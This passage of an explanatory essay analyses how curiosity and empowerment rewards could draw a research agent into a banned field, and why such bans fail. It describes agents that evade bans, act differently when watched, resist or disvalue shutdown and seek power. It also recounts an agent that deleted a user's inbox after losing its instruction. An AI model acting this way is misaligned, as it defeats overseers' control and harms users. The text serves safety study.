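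Here ν(e) is the probability that one hypothesis ν gives to the observation, w(ν) is the agent's belief in that hypothesis, and ξ(e) is the agent's overall forecast, which averages the hypotheses by belief. If a coin is fair under every hypothesis, ν(e) and ξ(e) are both ½, so the logarithm of their ratio is zero. The entropy-seeking agent still expects 1 bit from the toss, but the newer, information-seeking agent expects 0 bits because it responds only when hypotheses predict different results. If a test would come out positive under one hypothesis and negative under another, with even odds between them, each hypothesis gives its own result a probability of 1 where the overall forecast gives ½, so both agents expect 1 bit.

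The same formula keeps the information-seeking agent out of inescapable traps, where it would observe the same thing whatever it did. An agent designed to predict its future correctly might enter one. The information-seeking agent assigns no value to entering, since all its hypotheses predict the same observations there and it would lose the chance to learn anything else.

The formula suggests that threatening to switch the agent off permanently if it enters the no-go area would mostly delay its entry until it had nothing else to learn. Suppose permitted work still offers 10 bits and class K offers 3, which the agent would collect just before the shutdown. Entering now yields 3 bits, staying out yields 10, and finishing the permitted work before entering yields 13.

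Orseau and colleagues also prove that their agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. Leike and Hutter explain that an ordinary Bayesian reward-maximiser, by contrast, learns how well its own policy does but generally not what would have happened if it had acted differently. The guarantee Orseau and colleagues prove is a problem for a no-go area, because an agent that can predict what any synthesis would produce, including those it never ran, has learned the facts that the fact ban was meant to keep from it. No program can run these ideal agents exactly. Leike and Hutter show that a program can approximate a nearly optimal one better the longer it runs, though it can never determine how close the approximation is.

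### Why a substitute will not do

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau compared four kinds of agent by giving each a "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. The reward-maximising agent uses the box to show itself the maximum reward of 1. If it would earn an average reward of r without the box, it is certain to use the box once it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r) to the box existing, and it may do so at lower probabilities. For r = 0.5, this threshold is two thirds. The agent with a fixed goal fakes the observations that signal success. The agent that aims to predict correctly feeds itself a predictable sequence.

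The knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box. It wrote the program that produces the fake observations, so it learns nothing from them, and they block its view of the outside world, where it could learn something. Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments rather than full proofs. Orseau told Muehlhauser that an agent cannot put new knowledge into its surroundings because it already knows what it would put there. He suspected but was not certain that knowledge-seeking is the only non-trivial goal with this property.

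Designers therefore cannot satisfy such an agent with a staged version of the restricted field, though they could satisfy an agent that maximises a reward signal by raising the signal. Suppose they give the solvent agent a database of invented measurements for class K. If the agent recognises the data as invented, it learns something about its designers but nothing about X, and it can still gain all 3 bits from the real field. Orseau's agents would always consider the possibility that the data are invented, because their hypotheses include every computable explanation of what they see.

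A less thorough agent might be fooled, and its interest would then fall. If it were 99% sure of a wrong candidate and spread the other 1% over the remaining seven, it would expect only 0.11 bits from a perfect test. But a single accurate result would then give it 9.5 bits, and meanwhile the agent would be running the laboratory with false beliefs about which compounds are poisonous.

### A finite reward that stays available

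The expected information gain about X from any set of tests cannot exceed the agent's initial uncertainty about X, so class K can never bring more than 3 bits on average for learning X. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) uses this limit to show that an agent that explores in proportion to expected information gain gradually stops exploring. The limit can be finite even for an agent that considers infinitely many hypotheses, provided it assigns most of them very little probability. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) proves that the prior it uses, which covers infinitely many programs, has finite entropy.

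With a curiosity weight of β = 0.5, this limit means that the solvent agent will never give up more than 1.5 units of task reward on average to learn X, however long it stays. The count bonus in the earlier example was worth up to 18 units over 100 visits. But class K surely contains more unknowns than X, and the limit for the whole class depends on the agent's uncertainty about all of them together.

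While the ban holds, the reward for forbidden knowledge does not shrink. Suppose permitted chemistry starts with 20 bits of uncertainty, and each month's work in any field removes half of that field's remaining uncertainty. Permitted work then yields 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 bits in the first four months. A first month on class K would yield 1.5 bits whenever it began, so from the fourth month on it would be the most rewarding thing the agent could do. The agent could honestly reduce the 1.5 bits only by learning about X some other way, such as by studying the neighbouring classes J and L, which the fact ban forbids.

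There are two exceptions to the limit. Sun and colleagues point out that an agent tossing a coin of unknown bias can keep learning forever, because the bias has infinitely many decimal places. However, the total gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of tosses. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the first 100 tosses yield about 2.7 bits and the first 10,000 yield about 6.0, so each further bit takes roughly four times as many tosses in total. If the restricted fact is a quantity, such as an exact lethal dose, the reward for learning it never runs out, but most of it comes early.

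The other exception is that the separate gains in a single run can add up to far more than the overall change in belief, as Sun and colleagues show. Suppose an agent starts at 50% on a yes-or-no question, moves to 90% on a misleading result and then returns to 50%. It collects 0.53 bits on the way up and 0.74 on the way down. The total is 1.27 bits, even though its belief is back where it started and the question never held more than 1 bit of uncertainty. A proper Bayesian reasoner can't expect to gain from such swings, because its total gains are, on average, no more than its initial uncertainty. That limit isn't guaranteed for a language model's stated beliefs, which may not follow Bayes' rule.

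### How AutoDiscovery measures surprise

AutoDiscovery, which searches datasets for hypotheses whose test results change a language model's beliefs, is the clearest case of this kind of reward in a working research agent. To measure the model's belief in a hypothesis, Agarwal and colleagues ask it n times whether the hypothesis is true and count the "true" answers, k_before. After the system tests the hypothesis, they ask n more times with the results in the prompt and count the "true" answers again, k_after.

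They treat each set of answers as evidence about an underlying degree of belief between 0 and 1, and describe that belief with a Beta distribution. This is a curve with two parameters that act as running totals of "true" and "false" answers, each starting at 1:

- Before: Beta(1 + k_before, 1 + n − k_before)
- After: Beta(1 + k_before + k_after, 1 + 2n − k_before − k_after)

The average of Beta(a, b) is a/(a + b). "Bayesian surprise" is the divergence of the second curve from the first, which is the information gain formula applied to the degree of belief. Agarwal and colleagues then add a belief-shift rule, under which a result counts only if the average crosses from one side of 50% to the other or moves away from exactly 50%. The reward is 1 for a result that counts and 0 for any other, whatever the size of the surprise.

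The table below applies this to ten samples. In each case, the model answers "true" all ten times after the test. Surprise is in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits).

| What the model believed beforehand | "True" before | Average before | Average after | Surprise (nats) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar field, correct and confident | 9 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Leaning the right way | 6 of 10 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 1.14 | 0 |
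| Evenly divided | 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1.49 | 1 |
| Ignorant, leaning the wrong way | 4 of 10 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 1.93 | 1 |
| Confident and wrong | 1 of 10 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 4.12 | 1 |

In a familiar field, a search gets no reward for confirming what the model already predicts. In a field the model has little information about, the same experimental result produces over five times as much surprise, so the search is rewarded. If the restrictions have worked, a restricted field is likely to be one the model has little information about.

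The search builds a tree of hypotheses, each based on the results above it on its branch. The system scores each branch by adding the share of its past tests that produced a surprise to a bonus that is larger for branches it has tried less often, and uses the score to decide which branch to extend. A surprising result raises the score of every hypothesis above it on the branch, so a single surprise on a compound close to class K would make the system more likely to propose follow-up tests in the same direction.

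Agarwal and colleagues ran the system with GPT-4o on data from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, including a dataset on donors with Alzheimer's disease. It beat the other search methods on 17 of the 21 datasets, and unlike them it was still finding surprises at almost its original rate near the end of its budget. The researchers also asked people with master's degrees or doctorates in scientific fields to judge 1,620 hypotheses, with three people judging each one. Of the findings selected using Bayesian surprise, 67% also surprised the human judges. When the researchers instead rewarded the search for hypotheses the model labelled surprising, interesting or useful, 11%, 15% and 21% of the findings surprised the judges, respectively.

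These results make Bayesian surprise a good reward for discovery and, for the same reason, a worrying one near a restricted field. At a rate of two thirds, a hazardous finding that surprised the model would often be new to specialists too. Agarwal and colleagues urge caution about running open-ended discovery systems without sufficient guardrails. Their system can only analyse the data it receives, so for now its designers can keep it out of a field by withholding that field's data.

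### Paying twice for the same discovery

Unlike true information gain, AutoDiscovery measures every surprise against the language model's original beliefs and ignores what the search has already found. If one test establishes that class K compounds with a certain ring are potent, ten close variants of that hypothesis can each still earn a reward. The upper limit on the total reward then no longer applies, and the agent can keep earning reward from a restricted field.

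In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (June 2026) measured how often this happens. Before asking the model what it believed about a hypothesis, they showed it the 25 most similar findings from earlier in the search. This reduced the number of surprises in an average run of 200 hypotheses from 85 by 32, or 37.5%. Human experts' estimates of the problem were a little lower. They judged that earlier findings already gave substantial evidence on 30% of the hypotheses AutoDiscovery had flagged as surprising in neuroscience and 25% in social science.

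The researchers then rewarded the search only for results that were still surprising given earlier findings. The search tested different hypotheses but found nearly the same number of these surprises. Changing how it chose the next hypothesis did help. The researchers discarded candidates on which the earlier findings alone moved the model's belief by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and from the rest they favoured those least similar to anything already tested. Together, the two changes raised the number of such surprises by 31% on average.

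The two changes have opposite effects on the incentive to explore a restricted field. Discarding what earlier findings already imply should stop the agent from being rewarded repeatedly for one forbidden discovery, which restores something like the upper limit. It would also remove hypotheses about class K that work on J and L had more or less settled. Favouring the least similar candidates works like a novelty bonus, and a field that a ban has kept out of the search is likely to contain such candidates. The new version also drops the 50% line and counts any shift of at least 0.3 in the average answer. Under that rule, a model that correctly answered "true" 6 times out of 10 beforehand would earn a reward if nearly all its answers became "true", so even more hypotheses in a half-known field would earn rewards.

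### Removing hazardous material from the training data

Some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a language model by removing hazardous material from its training text. The formulas above imply that this raises the reward for rediscovering the material. The argument below is derived from those formulas, not from experiments.

A model that had read the literature on class K might answer "true" nine times out of ten to a correct hypothesis about its potency, and testing that hypothesis would earn AutoDiscovery nothing. With that literature filtered out, the same model might answer "true" only four times out of ten, and the test would earn the full reward. If the informed model leans the right way on 90 out of 100 hypotheses and the filtered model, which can only guess, on 50, conclusive tests would earn up to 10 rewards with the informed model and up to 50 with the filtered one.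 Pure information gain also gives the less informed agent more to earn. An agent that already knows X expects 0 bits from studying it, and an agent that has eight equally likely candidates expects 3.

Several things could weaken the effect. A model trained on well-filtered data may lack the concepts needed to form the hypothesis that would earn the reward. It may have no access to relevant data or instruments. It may also be worse at chemistry in general, and so worse at designing the tests. The effect should be strongest when the filter removes the specific findings but leaves the surrounding science intact, because the model can then work out which questions to investigate and how to answer them. A careful developer would aim for this kind of filter because it does the least damage to legitimate work.

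Filtering can still make sense. A model that doesn't know X can't reveal it, and a large incentive to find out does no harm if the agent has no means of doing so. The problem arises when developers put a filtered model in a laboratory and reward it for learning.

A possible remedy is to use an unfiltered model to measure surprise while the filtered model runs the experiments. The unfiltered model would already predict the answers about class K, so rediscovering them would bring little reward. But the reward would then leak information. If the filtered model confirms a hypothesis about class K and receives no reward, it can infer that the unfiltered model already predicted the result, and that the result is sound.

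### Compression progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber's compression progress treats learning as finding a shorter description of what the agent has already seen. The reward is the number of bits saved:

r = C(old model, data) − C(new model, data)

C is the length of the description in bits, including the bits needed to state the model's rules. Both terms use the same data, so collecting more data does not by itself produce a reward.

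Suppose the solvent agent has tested 200 compounds from the permitted class J, and half of them were potent. Without a rule to predict potency, it needs 1 bit to record each result, or 200 bits. Then it notices that potency in class J nearly always depends on one chemical group. Stating the rule takes 40 bits and listing the exceptions takes 10, so the description shrinks to 50 bits and the agent is rewarded for the 150 bits saved. It gets no reward for thinking of the same rule again, or for a record of 200 coin tosses, which no rule will shorten.

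The agent therefore earns reward from patterns it can learn but has not yet learned, and the amount in a given week depends on how quickly it can learn them. This may favour restricted topics close to permitted ones, because the agent can reuse its methods and rules that partly apply, while in a remote field it would have to start from scratch. The table illustrates this with invented figures for a week that yields 200 new results.

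| Subject of the week's work | Bits needed with the old model | Bits needed with the improved model | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class J, which the agent already understands | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Random static | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| A remote permitted field | 200 | 190 | 10 |
| Class K, forbidden but similar to J | 160 | 60 | 100 |

A count-based novelty bonus would be the same for the remote field and class K if the agent had visited neither. In this example, the compression-progress reward is ten times as large for class K, because the rule for class J needs only a modest correction to fit it. The remote field might well yield more reward over several years. Class K would also lose its advantage if the agent knew J and L well enough to predict K, but by then it would already have learned the restricted fact.

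Compression progress can even reward an agent for working out a restricted fact without leaving the permitted field. Suppose the laboratory's archive holds 20,000 old results from classes J and L, and the exceptions to the agent's rules take up 1,000 bits. If X, the feature that makes class K so poisonous, is also present in a weaker form in some of those compounds, it might account for half of the exceptions. Stating the new rule takes 40 bits, so the agent would earn 460 for thinking of it, far more than it would earn from a week of forbidden experiments. The reward increases with the size of the archive.

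A situation ban doesn't prevent this, since the agent only rereads data it was allowed to collect. The fact ban, which limits what the agent's observations may reveal about X, is harder to apply than it looked, because a real agent may draw the conclusion years after collecting the data, without observing anything new. A perfect reasoner would have drawn it as soon as the data came in, when an auditor could have caught it.

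## What empowerment pays for restricted capabilities

Empowerment rewards an agent for what it could do, whereas information gain and compression progress reward it for what it finds out. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) drew partly on board games such as Othello, in which the player with more available moves is usually better off. They wanted a single measure of having options, whatever the options are for. An agent that maximises empowerment is drawn to a forbidden field by the techniques, tools and access it could get there, and only indirectly by the facts.

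### Counting reachable outcomes

Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent's surroundings as a communication channel. The message is a sequence of actions, and the signal at the other end is what the agent's sensors read afterwards. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

E = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the action sequence, S′ is the later observation, and the maximum is over all probability distributions on action sequences. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also called *Empowerment*, stress that empowerment measures potential, since the agent calculates how it could affect the world and need not do any of it.

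In a deterministic world, empowerment is log₂ N, where N is the number of distinct outcomes the agent can reach. Mutual information is H(S′) − H(S′|A), and the second term is zero because the actions determine the outcome. The remaining term, H(S′), is largest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely, which gives log₂ N. Two routes to the same outcome count once, and noise in the results lowers empowerment.

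Suppose the solvent agent's permitted methods let it make any of 8 distinguishable products in a day. Its empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A restricted technique from work on class K would let it finish each product in 8 different ways, raising the number of possible products to 64 and its empowerment to 6 bits.

The agent would collect these 3 extra bits at every step. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) defines an empowerment-maximising policy as one that maximises the discounted sum of empowerment over the states it visits. At γ = 0.99, a permanent gain of 3 bits per step adds up to 300 bits, or 150 units of reward at β = 0.5. Under information gain, learning X, the forbidden fact about class K, earned at most 1.5 units on average.

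Because empowerment is logarithmic, the gain depends on whether the technique adds to the agent's existing outcomes or multiplies them. Adding 56 products to a repertoire of 1,000 would raise empowerment by 0.08 bits, while letting the agent finish each of the 1,000 in 8 ways would again raise it by 3 bits. Such general-purpose techniques therefore attract a capable agent as strongly as a limited one.

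The ban affects the count only if it changes what the agent can do. The count stays at 8 if the equipment blocks the technique, but a penalty for using the technique leaves it at 64. The agent can then earn the full empowerment reward by acquiring the technique, even if it never uses it.

Ji and colleagues' paper contains a small analogue. Their agent starts at the bottom of a hallway in a grid world, and a key at the top opens regions it otherwise can't enter. The agent is rewarded only for empowerment, not for getting the key or anything in the regions it opens. It still fetches the key, then goes to the middle of the room, where it can reach the most places.

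### Facts, recipes and tools

Knowledge raises empowerment when it makes the results of actions predictable. Suppose two unlabelled bottles hold an acid and a base, and the agent can add either to a solution and read the pH. If it doesn't know which is which, its choice of bottle carries no information about the reading, so its empowerment is zero, rising to 1 bit once it knows.

That calculation uses the agent's own knowledge. An outside observer who knows what is in the bottles would put the agent's empowerment at 1 bit all along, since each bottle has a definite effect. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, distinguish these as subjective and objective empowerment, and the choice matters for restricted capabilities. If the agent already has the equipment to carry out a forbidden recipe, learning the recipe increases its subjective empowerment but not its objective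 empowerment, because the products were always within reach. The table uses the subjective version and compares it with information gain.

| What the agent acquires | Information gain | Rise in empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| The year in which chemists first made class K (8 equally likely candidates) | 3 bits, once | 0 |
| X, when no equipment can alter that feature | 3 bits, once | 0 |
| X, when knowing it opens up the 64 products | 3 bits, once | 3 bits at every step |
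| A sealed cartridge that runs the technique in a way the agent never learns | 0 | 3 bits at every step |

A fact ban would not rule out the cartridge, because the ban limits only what the agent can learn about X from its observations. Designers who use an empowerment reward therefore also need a capability ban, which forbids the agent from having any way to use the technique.

Empowerment does not reward unfamiliarity, however. Salge and colleagues write that an agent with high empowerment and little knowledge of its surroundings is in a "perfectly satisfactory" position by this measure. A restricted field that offered no extra control would not attract the agent, however long the ban had lasted. The attraction can also appear suddenly. Empowerment counts only outcomes within a set number of steps, and Klyubin and colleagues note that it jumps when something the agent can manipulate comes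 within that horizon. If the solvent agent's horizon were one week, a technique that takes a month to obtain would add nothing to its empowerment until the agent was within a week of having it.

### Does curiosity itself lead to power-seeking?

The usual explanation of why an AI system might seek power is that resources and freedom of action are instrumentally useful for almost any goal. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that power-seeking can also come directly from curiosity and empowerment. In their example, an agent chooses between a region with many possible actions and one with few. If both bring the same short-term reward, an agent that looks only at that reward is indifferent, while an agent that seeks empowerment prefers the region with more actions. They extend the worry to "an AI scientist pursuing scientific truth purely out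 of intellectual curiosity".

Their formal argument concerns Self-AIXI, a version of the ideal reward-maximiser AIXI that learns by predicting its own actions instead of searching through every possible future. They add a term that pulls its current policy ζ toward the optimal policy π\*, and they connect that term to variational empowerment, an approximation that a learning system can compute:

variational empowerment = empowerment − Σ D(π\* ‖ ζ)

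D is the divergence between the two policies, and the sum runs over the steps ahead. Earlier work showed that, under suitable conditions, Self-AIXI performs as well as AIXI in the long run. Hayashi and Takahashi infer that the divergence shrinks to zero, that variational empowerment therefore reaches its maximum, and that AIXI "emerges as an agent that maximizes empowerment".

The equation follows from Hayashi and Takahashi's definitions, one of which sets the probability of an action, once the outcome is known, equal to the optimal policy's probability of choosing it. The last step is an interpretation that goes beyond the equation. If the solvent agent's empowerment is 3 bits and the divergence is 1 bit, its variational empowerment is 2 bits. Learning raises that to 3 by improving the approximation, but gives the agent no reason to acquire the technique that would raise its true empowerment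 from 3 bits to 6. Hayashi and Takahashi describe their results as primarily conceptual, report no experiments, and assume unlimited computing power and an agent that already assigns some probability to the true description of its world.

They also treat empowerment and curiosity as nearly the same thing. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) sets out the connection more carefully. In active inference, a theory both papers use, an agent without preferences about outcomes maximises the information its observations give it about hidden states of the world. Empowerment concerns the information its actions carry into its observations. The two quantities are related but can differ, as they do for the year and the cartridge in the table.

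A simpler argument better supports the remark about the AI scientist. An agent that plans for information gain would seek instruments and budgets for the same reason it would ask for access to a locked database. This is the instrumental explanation again, with power as the means and knowledge as the goal. Among the curiosity rewards, only empowerment makes control an end in itself.

### How well agents can now maximise empowerment

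For most of its history, empowerment was too hard to compute for this to matter much in practice. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. With five possible actions, ten steps allow almost 10 million sequences. Continuous quantities such as temperature are also difficult, because without noise an agent can reach infinitely many distinct outcomes and the capacity is infinite. *C-STEP* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring how widely the reachable outcomes can spread. It shows that a small amount of sensor noise shifts every state's score equally, so the noise doesn't affect how the states rank.

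*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that works in much larger worlds. One policy learns a set of skills, which are distinct ways of behaving from a given starting point. A classifier predicts which skill was used from where it led. More reliable predictions indicate that the agent can bring about more distinct futures, and the classifier's success rate gives a lower bound on empowerment. A second policy receives that estimate as its reward and learns to reach states where many skills are available.

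In Craftax-Classic, a survival game with 22 achievements, agents trained this way for a billion steps unlocked 7 or 8 achievements per run with no task reward. The best earlier result for an intrinsic reward with the same amount of training was about 5.5. The agents gathered materials, made tools, built shelters, and avoided or killed enemies. Two older methods for maximising empowerment mostly failed in the simpler simulated worlds used for comparison. In one variant, though, the new method gave a high score to an agent that had learned only tiny, meaningless movements that the classifier could tell apart.

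Theorists had predicted that agents would gather tools and resources, and an agent in a laboratory would also have some to gather. It is less certain whether the extra control would help with the task. *The Geometry of Empowerment* proves that in worlds with finitely many states, high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to an unknown reward, provided the reward is equally likely to favour any state. The guarantee fails when some states are more likely to matter than others, as in a search for better solvents. The designers could end up with an agent that is attracted to class K but is little better at its task.

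### Counting only permitted outcomes

An obvious fix is to exclude forbidden outcomes from the count, which the mathematics easily allows. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, include a "sensor" in their formula that selects which parts of the future state matter, and *Scaling Empowered Agents* restricts the classifier's input in a similar way.

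If all 56 additional products are forbidden, the repair nearly works. Code that labels each of them "forbidden" leaves 9 distinguishable outcomes, or 3.17 bits, so a small attraction remains. The code can remove it by recording every forbidden product as the same permitted product, which brings the count back to 8.

But suppose 24 of the 56 are harmless compounds that the agent is allowed to make but can't produce with its permitted methods. The restricted technique then raises the number of permitted outcomes from 8 to 32, or from 3 bits to 5, so the repair has removed 1 of the 3 bits of attraction. An agent maximising task reward has the same kind of motive to take a detour through a no-go area.

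In Ji and colleagues' soccer experiment, a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, shares an arena with a ball. When the researchers measured empowerment over everything in the scene, the ant walked to the middle of the arena and could ignore the ball. When they measured it over only the ball's position, the ant walked to the ball and stayed close, ready to kick it in any direction. The ant's own position now mattered only as a means of controlling the ball. In Craftax-Classic, they measured empowerment over only the agent's inventory and deliberately left out its health. The agents still learned to survive, because a dead agent can't control its inventory.

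A stricter version would also exclude every action sequence that uses the restricted technique. The 24 harmless compounds would no longer count, and empowerment would stay at 3 bits with or without the technique. This is feasible for a listed laboratory procedure, but much harder when the agent has learned X and uses that knowledge to choose among permitted steps, because no single step shows that the choice depended on it.

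Either version can also make the agent too avoidant. If the agent could reach only 4 permitted outcomes within its horizon while working in the class K laboratory, its count there would be 2 bits instead of 3, and it would give up reward to stay out.

### Empowerment as a safeguard

Some researchers see empowerment as a way to make agents safer. A robot that has fallen down a stairwell or jammed its own arm has little control left, so low empowerment is a sign of a state that is hard to leave. *C-STEP* applies the idea to safe learning for mobile agents. In *Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Rifel (2025) proposes penalising any move into a low-empowerment state. He plans to test this on a robot arm in a workspace with no-go zones, but the paper reports only the results he expects.

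Such a filter might stop the solvent agent from ruining its only measuring chamber. It offers no protection against the restricted technique, because that technique gives the agent more control. It would also let through a leak that poisoned people in the next building but left the agent's equipment intact. The filter would class a shutdown among the worst states, because an agent that has been switched off controls nothing.

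Another approach is to maximise people's empowerment instead of the agent's. Shah and colleagues compared agents that maximise their own empowerment with agents that maximise someone else's. When two physically connected agents each maximised their own, they cooperated if they were about equally strong and formed a dominance hierarchy if they weren't. An assistant that maximises human empowerment would at least not be directly rewarded for its own control. But it would be rewarded for giving its users the class K technique, which would increase their options from 8 products to 64.

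*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, November 2026) makes a more general criticism, that channel capacity does not depend on what anyone wants. In its example, a person has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and a robot can help in one of two ways. The robot can free up a board of seven switches while blocking all four goals. The person can then flip one switch or none at each step, which gives 8 options, so three steps give 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. Or the robot can freeze the board and make every goal attainable. The person can then reach one of four goals at one of three moments, or none, which makes 13 possible histories and 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment therefore frees the board and blocks the goals. With more switches or more steps,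 the difference in bits between the two options grows without limit.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also cite a preprint in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27 to 56% of randomly generated environments. They recommend measuring how many of people's possible goals are attainable, though they don't consider that a safe objective by itself either.

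Empowerment's disregard for what the options are might also help designers keep an agent away from a restricted field. An agent that seeks knowledge can't be satisfied with a substitute, but an empowerment-maximising agent values harmless options as much as dangerous ones. Suppose the designers gave the solvent agent a panel of switches with 512 settings, and it had time each day to use either the panel or the laboratory. The restricted technique would then raise its options from 520 to 576, a gain of only 0.15 bits instead of 3. The agent wouldn't have to use the panel, because the reward is for having options rather than for using them. If it could use both on the same day, however, the options would multiply, and the technique would again be worth the full 3 bits.

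## Whether to make curiosity a goal, a training aid or neither

All the curiosity rewards described so far can draw an agent into a restricted field, so designers should ask whether a research agent needs one. They can make curiosity a permanent part of the agent's goal, use it only during training, or leave it out. The solvent agent's earlier choice between a week on forbidden class K (5 units of task reward and 3 of curiosity) and a week on permitted class J (4 and 2) illustrates the difference.

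| Design | Reward the agent would give up to work on K |
|---|---|
| Curiosity is the only goal | 1, rising to 3 |
| Task reward and curiosity, throughout | 2, rising to 4 |
| Curiosity during training only | 2 in training, 1 afterwards at best |
| No curiosity reward | 1 |

The price rises in the first two rows as J becomes familiar. The 1 unit in the last row is instrumental interest.

### Curiosity as the goal

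Elon Musk is the best-known advocate of making curiosity an AI's purpose. When he launched xAI in 2023, he proposed an AI that would be as curious and truth-seeking as possible. He argued, in remarks quoted by Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), that such an AI would favour people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He preferred this to programming morality into the AI, which would require someone to decide whose morality to use.

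Musk made this argument again in an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast on 20 October 2026. According to a Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he argued that a curious AI would find a civilisation spread over several planets far more informative than a dead universe. He also doubted that people could give binding orders to a system a million times more intelligent than they are. In another interview, transcribed by Cockatoo, he called it "an exercise in vanity" to think that he would control such an AI.

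His argument gives no reason to expect a curious AI to leave restricted knowledge alone. It relies on a curious mind valuing whatever it can still learn from, and a sealed field is full of things the AI has not learned. Nor could anyone ban the AI from class K, because under the plan nobody can give it binding orders.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies usually harms the flies. Much of his reply concerns human survival, such as the possibility that a curious superintelligence would dissect a few thousand people and then study simulations instead because they take fewer resources. But three of his points apply equally to an agent in a laboratory.

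The first is that curiosity does not distinguish good questions from bad ones. Alexander imagines an AI that finds it as interesting to make future AIs misaligned as to make them aligned. Similarly, an agent rewarded only for learning would have no preference between finding an antidote to class K and finding a more potent member of it, if it learned as much from either.

Alexander also points out that an AI built to follow orders can be told to be curious and later told to stop, but people who start with a maximally curious AI lose that control. This is probably his most important point for a no-go area, because designers will need to extend the ban when they discover an unforeseen hazard.

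Finally, he argues that training may not produce the intended kind of curiosity. Rewarding curious-looking behaviour selects for any motive that produces it in training, and many motives would. The exception for a no-go area has the same weakness. If the solvent agent earns reward for investigating everything except class K, it might learn to avoid K, or to avoid whatever its supervisors are watching. Its supervisors couldn't tell which it had learned from how it behaves while they watch K.

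Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise a similar objection in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that nobody knows how to give an AI exact desires, and cite xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after being instructed not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. That episode involved a written instruction rather than a curiosity reward, so it is only loose evidence about the plan. They add that an AI that valued truth above everything else would be lethal, because happy, free people are not an efficient means of producing truths. This second objection is about survival, but a more modest version applies here, since such an AI would treat a ban as one more drawback to weigh against getting an answer.

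Musk has two worries that bear on how to write a ban. One is that teaching an AI what is good also teaches it the opposite, so a small change could reverse its aims. If that happened, an agent banned from class K would know exactly what to pursue. Alexander finds little evidence for this. He notes that OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard not to praise Hitler, and it simply refuses to do so. He adds that a curious AI could in principle flip too, and come to prefer boring things.

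Musk also worries, in 虎嗅网's translation, about forcing an AI to accept contradictions. His example is HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which had to deliver its crew to their destination while hiding the mission's purpose from them, and resolved the conflict by killing them. A ban needn't create such a conflict if the agent can openly decline to investigate something. Planting false data about class K would be closer to what Musk warns against, because the agent would have to reconcile the data with everything else it knew about chemistry.

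### Systems that never stop producing novelty

Some researchers want to build systems that keep generating new things indefinitely, without a fixed objective. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such open-ended systems are unpredictable by construction. Under the definition they adopt, an open-ended system must be both novel and learnable. It is novel if its later products keep getting harder to predict for an observer who stops learning at some point. It is learnable if an observer who keeps watching predicts later products better than one who stopped.

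Suppose a safety reviewer studies the solvent agent in January and then stops. The reviewer's model assigns 10% probability to the agent's February discovery and 1% to its December discovery. The error, measured as surprisal, grows from 3.3 bits to 6.6 bits, as the novelty condition requires. A reviewer who kept watching until November might have assigned the December discovery 5%, an error of 4.3 bits.

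Sheth and colleagues conclude that people can't judge in advance whether such a system's discoveries will be safe, and they mention discoveries that enable dangerous biological agents. With a conventional agent, an observer can at least make predictions from its fixed reward. This is a good argument against relying on a list of forbidden facts, written before the work begins, to define a no-go area, because the list will resemble the system's discoveries less the longer it runs.

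But the argument doesn't show that the system will enter any particular field. A program that produced ever stranger theorems about whole numbers could satisfy both conditions without revealing anything about poisons. Its output would predictably be theorems, even if nobody could predict which ones. Designers can therefore rely on limits that don't depend on foreseeing discoveries, such as a laboratory with no means of making class K. The learnability condition also implies that continued review does some good, although even a reviewer who never stops may fall behind.

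Long-running agents can also lose a ban from memory. Sheth and colleagues describe an agent built with the OpenClaw software that had been told to ask before acting on a user's email. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software condensed the earlier text and dropped that instruction. The agent began deleting the inbox, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. This happened without a novelty reward, so any research agent whose ban is kept only in its instructions could fail the same way.

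### Investigating because it is useful

One argument for having no curiosity reward is that an agent can investigate things without being curious. Soares argues in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that people confuse the behaviour with the motive. An AI that pursues difficult goals must notice surprises and study them until it can explain them, but it can do so because the explanations will be useful. He compares this to an AI that has to fetch coffee, which will avoid being hit by a truck even if it has no fear of death, because otherwise the coffee won't arrive.

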